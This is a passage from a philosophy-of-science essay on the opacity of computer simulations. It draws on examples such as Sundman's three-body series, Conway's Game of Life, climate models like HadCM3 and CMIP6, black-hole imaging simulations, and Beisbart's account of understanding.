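This tests Humphreys's reply to Frigg and Reiss that with an analytic solution the opacity "would disappear". The claim is right for the 290-year pendulum, at least for small swings, because the formula for the angle at a given time replaces about a trillion steps with one line. For the logistic map, the claim is only partly right. The formula explains why neighbouring sequences separate and how fast, which nobody could learn by checking the steps one at a time, but it hardly shortens the work of finding a distant value. Calculating the trillionth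 number in the sequence would require the starting angle to about 300 billion decimal places.

### An analytic solution that nobody can use

The three-body problem is to work out how three bodies, such as the Sun, the Earth and the Moon, move under one another's gravity. As with the double pendulum, too few quantities stay constant for the usual methods to work. Heinrich Bruns proved in 1887 that no algebraic constants exist beyond the ten already known. But as Henkel explains in *Sur la solution de Sundman du problème des trois corps*, this still allows a solution in the form of an infinite series. The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found one in work published between 1907 and 1913.

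The main obstacle was collisions, where the force becomes infinite and an ordinary series in powers of time breaks down. Sundman replaced time with a new variable, ω, which keeps advancing at a steady rate while time slows almost to a halt as two bodies approach each other. This makes collisions between two bodies harmless. Sundman also proved that all three bodies can meet at one point only if the system's total angular momentum is zero, and set that rare case aside. The last step was to squeeze the whole of the past and future into the interval between −1 and 1, with

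τ = tanh(πω/4B)

where B is a constant that depends on the angular momentum. The positions of the bodies are then sums of powers of τ, and these sums converge for every moment in time.

The last step also makes the solution impractical, because it maps nearly all of the future to values of τ just below 1, whose powers shrink very slowly. When ω is ten times B, τ is about 0.9999997, and its powers fall to a third only after more than three and a half million terms. When ω is twenty times B, this takes about 24 trillion terms. A review article, *The three-body problem* (2015), notes that millions of terms are needed even for insignificantly short times. In 1930 David Beloriszky calculated that astronomers would need at least 10 to the power of 8,000,000 terms. The blog post *An old galactic result* (2014) puts Sundman's series among the "galactic" algorithms, which are correct but never worth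 running. Calculating the motion step by step is far quicker and, according to Henkel, more reliable.

The series also does not help anyone understand the motion. Henkel points out that one cannot tell from its form how the three bodies behave, including whether the system is stable in the long run. Karl Weierstrass had foreseen something similar in an 1883 letter, where he complained that a series of this type would not suit the nature of the motions. By contrast, astronomers already had series by Anders Lindstedt, which Henri Poincaré proved generally do not converge. Poincaré still thought Lindstedt's method was one of the best available, because the first few terms quickly give a very good approximation.

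Taken literally, Humphreys's claim is therefore contradicted by Sundman's series. An analytic solution has existed for more than a century, yet the route from three starting positions to a prediction is no easier to follow than before. Humphreys could reasonably reply that this solution is not available in practice. But then opacity depends on whether a person can get from the formula to the result in a manageable number of steps, not on whether the solution is analytic, and Lindstedt's divergent series meets that standard better than Sundman's convergent one.

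### Weak emergence

Some systems may have no route to the result that a person could manage. Humphreys links the patterns that appear in agent-based models to the philosopher Mark Bedau's attempt to say what it means for large-scale behaviour to "emerge" from small parts without magic. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule for the parts and the system's external conditions (such as its starting state), but only by simulation.

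Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of them are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, and a five-cell "glider" moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out gliders and debris in all directions. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

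Weak emergence resembles essential opacity, but unlike essential opacity it does not depend on who is calculating. Bedau writes that even a "Laplacian supercalculator", an imaginary being with vast calculating power, would have to simulate the R pentomino, only much faster. Checking every cell of that region at every step would take about six million checks, or 71 days at one a second. That is tedious, but a person could do it, so the R pentomino's fate may be weakly emergent without being essentially opaque. The 290-year pendulum is the reverse case. Its trillion steps are far too many for a person to check, but for small swings a formula makes the simulation unnecessary.

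The definition requires that no other derivation exists, which is very hard to establish for a particular pattern. Bedau has a proof only for the more general statement that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary Life pattern will settle down. This follows because one can build a complete computer out of gliders and other Life patterns, and no general procedure can determine in advance whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. The proof does not rule out a clever argument about the R pentomino in particular. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection by the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others that weak emergence is really about what people can know, although Bedau intended it to describe the systems themselves.

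Even where no shortcut exists for single cases, people can still find regularities. Bedau notes that most random starting patterns in Life soon produce a glider, and that someone who runs enough of them can measure the probability quite accurately. People find such a law by observation, much as they would in biology, rather than by deriving it from the rule for the cells.

### Computational irreducibility

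The physicist Stephen Wolfram had argued for a more sweeping version of this idea a decade earlier. Much of theoretical physics consists of shortcuts, such as the pendulum formula, that give a system's later state without tracing every step in between. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, reasons that a shortcut is possible only if the predictor can do a more powerful kind of computation than the system itself. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, which can carry out any computation if set up in the right way. Nothing is more powerful than a universal computer in the relevant sense, so "no shortcut is possible" for these systems, which Wolfram calls computationally irreducible.

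For an irreducible system, the work of prediction keeps growing with the length of the process, even if one machine can do in a single step what another does in two. The claim applies to the system in general, but not necessarily to everything it might do. For example, the Game of Life can act as a universal computer, yet a two-by-two block in it is perfectly predictable.

Wolfram also argues more broadly that irreducibility is common in nature and that reducible systems may be the exception. The evidence for this is much weaker than the argument about universal computers. Wolfram admits that the known ways of building such computers inside physical systems are arcane. His main evidence is that scientists study many systems by simulation because they have found few shortcuts, but shortcuts may exist that they have not yet found.

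### Asking for less detail

Wolfram ends his paper by allowing that simpler computations may still answer some questions about irreducible systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld took up this possibility in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Physicists usually want a coarse-grained description, which groups small parts together and ignores the differences within each group, rather than an account of what every particle is doing.

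Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such descriptions in the simplest cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and checked whether some new rule correctly predicted the blocks' values. A rule passed only if running the original automaton and then grouping the cells gave exactly the same result as grouping them first and then running the new rule.

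Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If we group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as 1 only if all three of its cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A solid stretch of ten blocks therefore loses one block at each end with every step of rule 128. We can predict that it will vanish after five of these steps, or 15 steps of rule 146, without tracking the individual cells.

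Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the other 16 failed because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason. Many of the 240 coarse-grained versions are not much simpler than the originals, since a complicated rule may turn into one just as complicated.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's result for rule 110 is the one that bears most directly on Wolfram, but it is also the least impressive. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that they knew to be irreducible, because it can act as a universal computer. They coarse-grained it into rule 0, under which everything becomes 0 after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a description that records only whether each block reads 01010 is all 0s after the start. The survey *Prediction* (2010) cites this work as showing that rule 110 becomes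 relatively simple and predictable from the right perspective, which is true but makes the result sound more useful than it is. Rule 146 has a much more informative coarse description, but nobody had proved that it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an irreducible automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side. It has a simple coarse-grained law, but only because one can ignore the half that runs rule 110.

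An irreducible system can still obey simple laws on a larger scale, though those laws may not answer the questions people have. Physics offers better examples of such laws than rule 110 does. *Prediction* mentions the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in the air of an office. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature and pressure of the air obey simple laws.

Climate modellers similarly depend on averages of simulated daily weather. When Valdes and colleagues compared their copy of HadCM3 with the published results, they looked for agreement within the model's normal statistical variability. The averages are much less sensitive than the weather, but modellers usually still compute all the weather to get them. Some faster models replace much of the simulated atmosphere with simplified formulas, which makes them more like rule 128. However, they have no equivalent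 of Israeli and Goldenfeld's exact test, so somebody has to run the full model to find out how closely the simplified formulas agree with it.

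## When modellers cannot tell which part of a model produced the result

Suppose a team of clerks checked all 9.2 × 10¹¹ cell updates in the 400-year climate run and found no mistake. If the run still put too much rain over the tropics, the modellers could not tell from the clerks' records what to change. The excess rain might come from how the model represents clouds, the ocean or the interaction between them, or from a number that somebody adjusted ten years earlier to make up for a different fault.

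The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls climate models opaque because the features behind a model's successes and failures "are not always fully understood" by the people who make and use it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes this passage from a 2018 book. Humphreys's definition concerns elements of a process that a person does not know, whereas Winsberg's could still apply to someone who had seen every step.

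### Why the parts do not come apart

A climate model is made up of smaller models. The central one, called the dynamical core, applies the accepted physics of fluids, heat and motion to the grid. Others, called parameterizations, are simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as the one HadCM3 uses to estimate cloud cover. According to Lenhard's *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016), a cloud parameterization typically has more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most without a clear physical meaning.

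Engineers usually cope with complicated systems by dividing them into modules, testing each one and putting them together. In 2010 Winsberg and fellow philosopher Johannes Lenhard argued that this fails for climate models. They say modellers lack "analytic understanding", the ability to identify how far each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O’Loughlin (2023) sets out their argument in detail before criticising it.

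It is hard to credit or blame one part of a climate model for a result because the sub-models act on one another while the program runs. Clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ocean, the ocean's warmth changes how much water evaporates, and the moisture changes the clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg call this "fuzzy" modularity. Suppose a new cloud scheme raises a model's predicted warming from 3.0 to 3.2 degrees, and a new chemistry scheme, added without the cloud scheme, does the same. With both, the predicted warming is 4.0 degrees. Each scheme adds 0.2 degrees by itself, but the other 0.6 degrees of the increase appears only when both are present, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

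Tuning makes it even harder to tell which part of a model produced a result. Modellers adjust uncertain numbers until the whole model agrees with known observations, so they judge each number by its effect in combination with all the others. Errors can then cancel. If real clouds reflect 50 units of sunlight and real dust reflects 5, a model with 47 for clouds and 8 for dust still gets the total right. Correcting only the dust value would make the total wrong. Lenhard points out that a better-founded cloud scheme can therefore need years of development before it competes with a well-tuned older one.

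The last part of the argument concerns the history of the code. Programmers call a clumsy fix that works a kludge (or kluge). Lenhard describes chemical engineers who simulated an absorption column, a large steel vessel used for reactions, using their own code and a commercial package whose code they could not see but knew to be poor. They altered their own code until the two ran together as expected. These alterations had no theoretical justification, and anyone who later replaced the package would have to find and remove them. When other code comes to depend on such fixes, they become "entrenched", a term Lenhard and Winsberg take from the philosopher William Wimsatt, and the only explanation for a line of code may be what somebody needed years ago.

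Lenhard concedes that kludges are avoidable in principle, and that a team with enough time and money could keep its code clean. Tuning is a more serious obstacle, because models of this kind do not work without it. It also makes verification harder to separate from validation, which is checking that a model fits the part of the world it represents. A cloud scheme is neither adequate nor inadequate until its parameters have values, and modellers can judge those values only by running the larger model. Philosophers call this confirmation holism, meaning that a test bears on a whole set of assumptions at once.

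### Finding errors anyway

Lenhard and Winsberg took their evidence from projects that compare climate models. The first large project began in 1989 and had 31 groups run their atmospheric models with the same observed sea temperatures. The organisers hoped to trace errors to particular components but had only limited success, and Lenhard and Winsberg report that later projects almost dropped the aim.

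O'Loughlin thinks the comparisons themselves may be why the disagreements went unexplained. The 31 models differed in many ways at once, and what people knew about each one was scattered among its developers. Such a project could fail to explain the disagreements even if every team understood its own model perfectly. The project did have some success. In 1995 Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 of the models and found that some implied an ocean carrying heat northward across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. They suspected that the simulated clouds were responsible, and tested this by replacing the clouds' simulated effect on radiation with values based on observations. The direction then came out right, which supported their suspicion.

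Researchers can trace a result more closely when they work with a single model. When developers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States gave their model new emissions data, it produced surface temperatures that were too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the part that simulates clouds, which responds to aerosols (fine particles in the air).

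A holist can always answer that the clouds were at fault only in combination with everything else, and perhaps only half at fault. O’Loughlin replies that if this answer is always available, no evidence could count against Lenhard and Winsberg, who themselves appeal to evidence. That seems enough to defeat the claim that diagnosis is impossible, but part of their argument still holds. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed that modellers should change only one thing at a time if they want to understand cause and effect. In the example of the two schemes, modellers who did this would find both contributions of 0.2 degrees but miss the 0.6.

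### The higher climate sensitivity of CMIP6

A harder case came with CMIP6, the sixth phase of an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments. Several of the new models warmed much more than their predecessors. Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, set out to find the reason in 27 of them. Their analysis rests on a simple energy balance:

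R = F + λT

Here R is the extra energy the planet takes in, F is the heating effect of added carbon dioxide, T is the warming, and λ (a negative number) measures how strongly the planet sheds energy as it warms. Warming stops when R reaches zero, so T = −F/λ. With F at 3.6 watts per square metre and λ at −1.2, the planet warms by 3 degrees. If λ is −0.8 instead, it warms by 4.5 degrees.

In the experiment, each centre abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model and runs the model for 150 years. Zelinka and colleagues plotted R against T for every model and fitted a straight line. The line's slope is λ, and they halved its intercepts to get the effect of a doubling. They then divided λ into contributions from clouds, water vapour, ice and other factors, using estimates of how much a small change in each alters the radiation leaving the planet.

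The warming from doubled carbon dioxide averaged 3.3 °C in the previous generation of models, with a range from 2.1 to 4.7. In the new generation it averaged 3.9 °C, with a range from 1.8 to 5.6. The wider spread was statistically significant, but the higher average was not. When Zelinka and colleagues exchanged the average F of the two generations, the average warming changed by 0.11 degrees, a fifth of the difference between the generations' averages. Exchanging the average λ changed it by 0.33 degrees, or about three-fifths. The remaining fifth came from a change in how F and λ vary together across models, so it belongs to neither alone, like the 0.6 degrees in the invented example.

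The change in λ came from clouds, mostly low clouds outside the tropics. These contributed 0.4 degrees of warming on average in the newer models, compared with 0.1 in the older ones. In the older models, low clouds over the southern oceans grew more extensive and held more water as the sea surface warmed, but in the newer ones they hardly responded. A plausible reason is that the newer models' clouds already contain more liquid water at temperatures below freezing, so they have less ice to lose.

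This is much more than Lenhard and Winsberg's argument would suggest. But it identifies a physical process rather than a piece of code, and Zelinka and colleagues warn that their explanation of the average may not hold for every model. They also allow that the stronger cloud feedback might be exposing unknown errors in other feedbacks. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference talk by Castillo Brache, addresses this puzzle. The new models represent clouds more realistically, yet the warming they predict is less believable, and adjusting the clouds may work only because something else in the model compensates.

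A later paper, *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks*, addresses the wider range, which the higher average does not explain. In the older generation, models whose clouds strongly amplified warming tended to have a weak F, so the two effects partly cancelled. In CMIP6, such models tend slightly to have a strong F, although this result depends on how researchers define F. The older models may therefore have agreed with one another partly because of a cancellation that is absent in CMIP6.

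In the other development, modellers traced a fault to the code itself. The American centre's CESM2 model, whose sensitivity is above 5 °C, made the last ice age much too cold. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022), in *LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2*, swapped different versions of its cloud schemes in and out and found that the newest ones caused the excess cooling. Removing an inappropriate upper limit on the number of ice particles in clouds, and calculating the clouds in shorter time steps, eliminated most of that excess and lowered the sensitivity to about 4 °C. The original and corrected models both reproduce twentieth-century warming well, so nobody could have found the fault from that record alone.

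### Eleven tests for a black hole

Astrophysicists have had less success with Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observed it in 2017. The makers of the resulting image, which shows a ring, trust it because different imaging methods agree. The image does not depend on simulations of the black hole, but they need simulations to interpret it, for example to work out how fast the black hole spins and how gas falls in.

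The collaboration describes these simulations in *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. V* (2023). Most begin with a doughnut of gas around the black hole, threaded by a weak magnetic field. The program treats this plasma (gas so hot that its electrons have separated from their nuclei) as a magnetised fluid in curved spacetime, and it soon becomes turbulent. The radio waves come from the electrons, but the fluid equations do not fix the electrons' temperature, because the particles collide too rarely to share their heat. The researchers therefore assign it afterwards with a formula. In the standard version, the ratio of the temperature of the ions (the nuclei) to that of the electrons is

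R = (R_high β² + 1)/(β² + 1)

where β is the gas pressure divided by the magnetic pressure. Where magnetism dominates, R is close to 1. Where gas pressure dominates, it approaches R_high, which the researchers vary from 1 to 160. Like the cloud schemes, the formula stands in for processes that the program does not compute. The researchers also scale the density of the gas until the simulated source is as bright on average as the real one.

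The researchers tested the models against eleven observational constraints. Five came from the telescope's own data, including the size of the source and the shape of the ring, four came from other observations, such as its brightness at other wavelengths, and two concerned how much the source varies over time. None of the standard models passed all eleven. Without the two constraints on variability, two models passed the other nine in every set of simulations, but nearly all the models flickered more than the real source does. The researchers then tried models that departed from the standard assumptions, with gas from the winds of nearby stars, tilted discs or other formulas for the electrons. Six of these passed every test at first, but each failed at least one after longer runs.

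Doboszewski and Elder distinguish opacity from failing a test. The pendulum formula also fails badly for a swing of 90 degrees, but anyone who has followed its derivation knows that the error comes from replacing sin θ with θ. The collaboration could not identify the cause of its models' failure. It thought the models were probably missing some physics, but it could not rule out that someone had measured or applied a constraint wrongly, or that the simulations predicted it poorly for numerical reasons. Researchers also check the simulations against inferences about the black hole that partly rely on the simulations. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the models are opaque in Winsberg's sense, because nobody can trace a particular assumption to the success or failure it causes. They contrast this with the black hole in the galaxy M87, for which a clear class of models reproduces the observations.

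Doboszewski and Elder have a point, although the difference from older science, where similar puzzles arose, is one of degree. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers did not know at first whether the cause was bad observations, a flaw in Newton's theory or an unseen planet. It turned out to be a planet, Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another planet, and this time the theory was wrong. Nobody calls Newton's equations opaque on that account. But Urbain Le Verrier could calculate by hand how an unseen planet would pull on Uranus, and work backwards to where it must be. An astrophysicist who suspects the electron formula has to change it, simulate again and see what happens.

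Research can also reduce this opacity. The collaboration estimated that many of the strongly magnetised models would fit if their variability fell by 30 per cent. *Two-temperature treatments in magnetically arrested disk GRMHD simulations* (2024) reports a reduction of roughly 10 per cent from computing the electrons' temperature during the simulation instead of assigning it afterwards. In *The 230 GHz Variability of Numerical Models of Sagittarius A\* II* (2024), Chan and Chan changed a second number in the temperature formula, which the standard version fixes at 1. For black holes that spin in the same direction as the gas, a higher value made the bright ring of light around the hole less transparent, which hid some of the flickering gas. For black holes without spin, the change had almost no effect on the variability. This is the kind of explanation Doboszewski and Elder found missing,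 but it accounts for only part of the excess. *Full-polarization millimeter wavelength variability of Sagittarius A\*, during the 2018 EHT campaign* (Albentosa-Ruiz, Washington and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total brightness again varied by less than 10 per cent in observations from April 2018, and the simulations still vary too much.

### Modular code and the number of paths

Besides being unable to tell which scientific assumption is at fault, modellers may face mistakes in the program itself. In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Newman argues that well-designed software is not opaque, since its modular structure reduces mistakes at the start, makes the remaining ones easier to correct and lets people add components in an orderly way.

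The obvious reply is Symons and Horner's point that a program with 300 yes-or-no branches has about 10⁹⁰ paths, too many to test. Modularity would help a great deal if the modules were truly separate. If the 300 branches were divided among 30 modules of ten branches each, every module would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths, and a computer could easily run all 30,720 tests. But testing the modules one by one is enough only if no module's behaviour depends on which path another took. Otherwise, the number of combinations is back to 10⁹⁰. Newman is therefore right about software whose modules are independent, but Lenhard and Winsberg claim that the modules of climate models are not.

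The number of paths through a program also matters more before a failure than after one. A large program has too many for anyone to certify it by testing everything it might do, but a programmer who already has a wrong answer needs to follow only the path that produced it. In scientific software, however, a wrong answer often looks much like a right one.

In *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), Les Hatton and Andy Roberts compared nine large commercial packages that oil companies used to look for deposits by processing the echoes of sound waves sent into the ground. Different firms had written the packages independently over about 20 years, all in Fortran and all based on the same or similar published algorithms. Given the same data and settings, the packages should have produced almost identical results. Instead, the average disagreement grew by about 1 per cent for every 4,000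 lines of code, far more than rounding would explain, and it was not random.

None of the nine firms could have seen this from its own output. The comparison does not show which package was right, or whether any was. Hatton and Roberts considered the industry's quality control better than average, so the disagreement is a reason not to trust good practice too readily. But they also reported obvious flaws to the developers to reduce the disagreement, which is the sort of correction Newman has in mind.

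Another kind of test varies the model's inputs and leaves the code unchanged. CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London with 940 parameters, helped guide the British government's response to Covid-19 in March 2020. In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) gave the uncertain parameters a range of plausible values, ran the code many times with different combinations, and calculated how much of the variation in the output came from each. The output was most sensitive to only 19 parameters. Up to two-thirds of the variation came from three of them: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how soon people with symptoms isolate, and how well social distancing works. The uncertainty in the output could be about three times the uncertainty in the inputs.

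Edeling and colleagues could say how much each of these inputs mattered without following the computation. Their method measures interactions separately, so it would pick up the 0.6 degrees in the climate example. But a large effect does not show that a parameter is wrong, and the method cannot measure the effect of a process missing from the model, because there is no parameter to vary. When Edeling and colleagues compared CovidSim's predictions with what happened in the epidemic, they found a substantial bias that the uncertain inputs did not explain. They attributed it to the model's structure and the scenarios its users chose, whose effects they had not measured.

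## Why checking every step would not yield understanding

Edeling and colleagues studied CovidSim without following its computations. Beisbart imagines the opposite case, in which Susan, a "super-scientist", knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked that they are correct. The simulation is transparent to her by Durán and Formanek's standard, but Beisbart argues that she may still not understand it.

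Even if Susan checked every step, she might not see how the computations connect. Suppose a variable v is above 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. Susan could know all these values without knowing that the earlier ones are the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

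The point about connections is the weaker of the two. Checking a step usually means working out its result from its inputs, and it is hard to see how Susan could do that without noticing what each result directly depends on. But people can lose track of connections over even a few steps, as the logistic map illustrates. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84 after one step and 0.87 after seven, and anyone can check all seven steps in a few minutes. If a slip had turned the 0.84 into 0.85, the checked list would not help the person work out the effect. They would have to recalculate every later step, and would end up with 0.10 instead of 0.87. The number of steps is not the difficulty here, since seven are easily surveyable.

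### Changed causes and changed results

To describe what Susan lacks, Beisbart turns to the philosopher Alison Hills. In *Understanding Why* (2015), Hills treats understanding why something is so as a matter of grasping how it relates to its explanation. If p is the result and q the explanation, a person who understands why p can do six things:

- follow someone else's explanation of why p
- put the explanation in their own words
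- infer p from q
- infer a changed result, p*, from a changed explanation, q*
- supply q when told that p
- supply q* when told that p*

For a pendulum, p might be a period of 2.01 seconds and q a length of one metre under the Earth's gravity. A student who has memorised this one pair of facts could pass for competent at four of the tasks. The exceptions are those with asterisks. Someone who grasps the formula can work out that a four-metre pendulum takes 4.01 seconds, and that a pendulum with a period of three seconds must be 2.24 metres long. These are the two abilities that matter most to Beisbart, because a person can know an explanation without having either. (A few philosophers deny that understanding goes beyond knowing an explanation, and Beisbart admits that the point is not entirely settled.)

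### A sea-level rise of 0.44 metres

Beisbart applies this test to HadCM3's prediction that average sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. An explanation of why the simulation gave this number could describe the process at any of three levels.

The hardware-level explanation starts from the computer's physical state at the beginning of the run and applies the laws of electrical circuits to reach a final physical state, which someone then has to translate into a sea level in metres. The computation-level explanation starts from the initial numbers and applies the algorithm. It also ends with a translation, and it assumes that the hardware worked properly. The model-level explanation starts from a simulated climate and applies the model's equations for the atmosphere and the ocean, which the program couples once per simulated day. It assumes that the program solved those equations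 accurately enough.

The explanations in terms of hardware and computation are far too detailed for anyone to know, but modellers can know the one in terms of the model. They know the starting state and the equations, and by testing the program they can make a good case that it solves the equations correctly. They have also seen that the run's output was 0.44 metres. Beisbart concludes that knowing why the result arose is "not too difficult".

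But this knowledge is limited. If the screen had shown 0.32 metres, the modellers could have offered the same explanation, that the result follows from this starting state, these equations and a working program. They can get from the explanation to the result only because they have already seen the result. In the same limited sense, anyone who knows the rules of the Game of Life and the five starting cells of the R pentomino knows why it settles down when it does.

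Understanding why the result arose is much harder. A modeller would need to say how far the 0.44 metres would move if the starting state were different, the model used another cloud scheme, or the program worked less well than intended. The model's equations have no analytic solution, the computations are too numerous to do by hand, and the circuits are too complicated to reason about. It is just as difficult to work backwards and find what change to the cloud scheme would give 0.32 metres. Susan has the complete computational explanation, which no real person could have, but she would still struggle to answer these questions.

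Beisbart accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and climate scientists have some of it. With the energy balance that Zelinka and colleagues used, they can calculate the warming from λ, which measures how strongly the planet sheds energy as it warms, or calculate λ from the warming. They therefore have both of the demanding abilities at a coarse level. But they cannot use the equation to find out which change to a cloud scheme would shift λ by a given amount, which they would need to know to repair the scheme.

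Beisbart therefore defines a particular use of a method, such as one run of a simulation, as opaque to the degree that average scientists would find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcome arose. He has in mind scientists who have built the simulation and just run it for the first time, so they already know its variables, its equations and how the program works. The method itself is as opaque as its typical uses, which exclude runs from special starting conditions that happen to have an analytic solution.

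Unlike Humphreys's definition, this one makes opacity depend on how hard it would be to find out why an outcome arose, not on whether a person has done so. A refrigerator is therefore not very opaque, even to someone who has never looked into how it works. People can also overcome this kind of opacity, unlike Humphreys's essential opacity. The definition is also broader than Humphreys's, since it applies to any method with an outcome, including particle accelerator experiments and machine learning.

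### What a rerun costs and what it leaves out

One objection is that scientists can answer questions about changed causes by changing the model and running it again. Climate scientists often do this. The 0.44-metre figure comes from a paper that compared sea level in two versions of the Hadley Centre's model.

Beisbart replies mainly that reruns take a lot of computer time. In a measurement Beisbart cites, simulating one month with a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on the main core of a Cell processor, the type of chip in the PlayStation 3. At that rate, the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. A scientist who lacks the computer time cannot make the inference, and one who has it must still wait for the answer. The wait makes the inference difficult, which is all that Beisbart's definition requires.

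This reply depends too much on the speed of computers. The Bristol group's version of HadCM3 would cover the same period in about 26 hours. If a future machine did it in a second, then by Beisbart's reasoning the difficulty would almost disappear. But a scientist who ran the model once would be no closer to knowing why the sea rises by 0.44 metres and not 0.32.

One of Beisbart's own examples suggests a better reply. In 2007 Matthew Collins and colleagues reran their climate model with changed settings, including how readily substances spread along certain surfaces in the ocean, to understand how such changes affect future warming. The simulations showed only small changes in the average temperature and in how efficiently the ocean took up heat, and the team wrote that the next stage would be "to understand why". They already knew what happened under each change they had tried, but they lacked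 an explanation that would let them say which other changes would also have small effects and which might have large ones.

A rerun also works in only one direction, from causes to results. To find out what would give a rise of 0.32 metres, a modeller has to guess a change, run the model and guess again. Ten uncertain settings with three plausible values each would give 59,049 combinations, and running them one after another at 26 hours each would take about 175 years. Clever sampling, like that used by Edeling and colleagues on CovidSim, needs far fewer runs. But several quite different combinations may give 0.32 metres, and the modeller then has to find out what they have in common.

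After rerunning a model enough times, modellers might learn to predict the effect of a change without running it again, either from learned rules or by intuition. Beisbart agrees that this helps but considers it demanding and limited. Experience may teach someone that rainfall increases when a certain parameter goes up, but usually not by how much. It also covers only changes within the model, and not, for example, what would happen if the hardware failed.

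Beisbart's definition deals with this kind of training by considering scientists who have run the simulation only once. On this definition, a modeller with years of practice has overcome some of the initial opacity. This is consistent, but it makes the definition a poor guide to how opaque a model like HadCM3 is to the people who rely on it, because the model has been in use for more than two decades and few of them are new to it.

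### Understanding through control

In *Surprised by a Nanowire*, Lenhard (2005) gives practised skill a larger role. He accepts that simulation models are opaque but argues that people can still gain a "pragmatic" understanding of the systems being modelled. People have this understanding if they can predict and steer a system's behaviour well enough to build things that work, even without deriving that behaviour from theory.

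Lenhard's main example is a simulation, published in 1990 by the physicist Uzi Landman and colleagues, of a nickel tip approaching a sheet of gold. At short distances, gold atoms jumped across to the tip, and when the researchers withdrew it, a wire of gold a few atoms thick formed behind it. Landman was amazed, because gold "is not supposed to do this". Experimenters confirmed the effect some years later with an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a fine tip. The program contained well-known laws of how atoms behave, but nobody had been able to derive the formation of the wire from those laws by reasoning. Lenhard calls this obstacle a complexity barrier.

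In another of Landman's simulations, two surfaces slid past each other with a lubricant in a gap a few billionths of a metre wide. The lubricant's long molecules settled into ordered layers, and friction rose. Landman's team then made the width of the gap oscillate slightly, which broke up the layers and lowered the friction.

The physicist Richard Feynman held that people understand an equation if they can tell what its solutions will be like without solving it. Lenhard contrasts this with simulation, where users develop a feeling for the consequences of equations by having the computer solve them many times, with variations. He compares this to medical research on animals, where researchers have learned to run informative experiments on organisms whose workings they only partly know. He does not deny that explanations from theory are better, but he thinks they may be out of reach in much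 of nanoscience.

Pragmatic understanding is closer to the abilities Hills describes than its contrast with theory suggests. An engineer who wants less friction and works out that the gap should oscillate has reasoned from a changed result to a changed cause. The lubricant case also includes an explanation, since the layers account for the friction and the oscillation disturbs the layers. The nanowire is a weaker example because nobody had any skill at predicting or controlling it when Landman first saw it, and its later confirmation mainly gave people a reason to trust the simulation. Such skill also extends only about as far as the cases people have tried. Landman said there was no way to extrapolate from how lubricants behave in bulk to how they behave in very small spaces.

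Because this skill depends on a computer, it is not obvious who has it. Beisbart considers the objection that reruns should not count, because the question is how people relate to simulations, and it would be odd to treat the simulation as part of the person. But if modellers may run a program to check that it works, it seems they should also be allowed to run it to understand it. Beisbart mentions the view, proposed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998, that a person's tools can be part of the person's mind. If it is the person and computer together that understand, many simulations may be much less opaque. Beisbart leaves the matter open.

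Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External representations and scientific understanding*, are more willing to count tools as part of thinking, and use this to explain how people can learn something new about the world by manipulating a model of it. Lenhard takes a similar view in *Calculated Surprises* (2019). Kevin Korb, reviewing the book, says it attributes understanding to the whole system of human and simulation, even when the human has no idea what the simulation is doing. Korb objects that one could just as well say that the system succeeds while the human lacks full understanding. In Korb's view, the new way of talking has no clear benefit and blurs the difference between understanding nature and being able to engineer it.

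Korb is right that the choice of words does not resolve the question. A physicist who needs pencil and paper for the derivation can still understand pendulums, so some use of tools must be acceptable. But even if we count the computer as part of the physicist, seeing from the formula that mass does not affect a pendulum's period is still different from finding this out by trying different masses.

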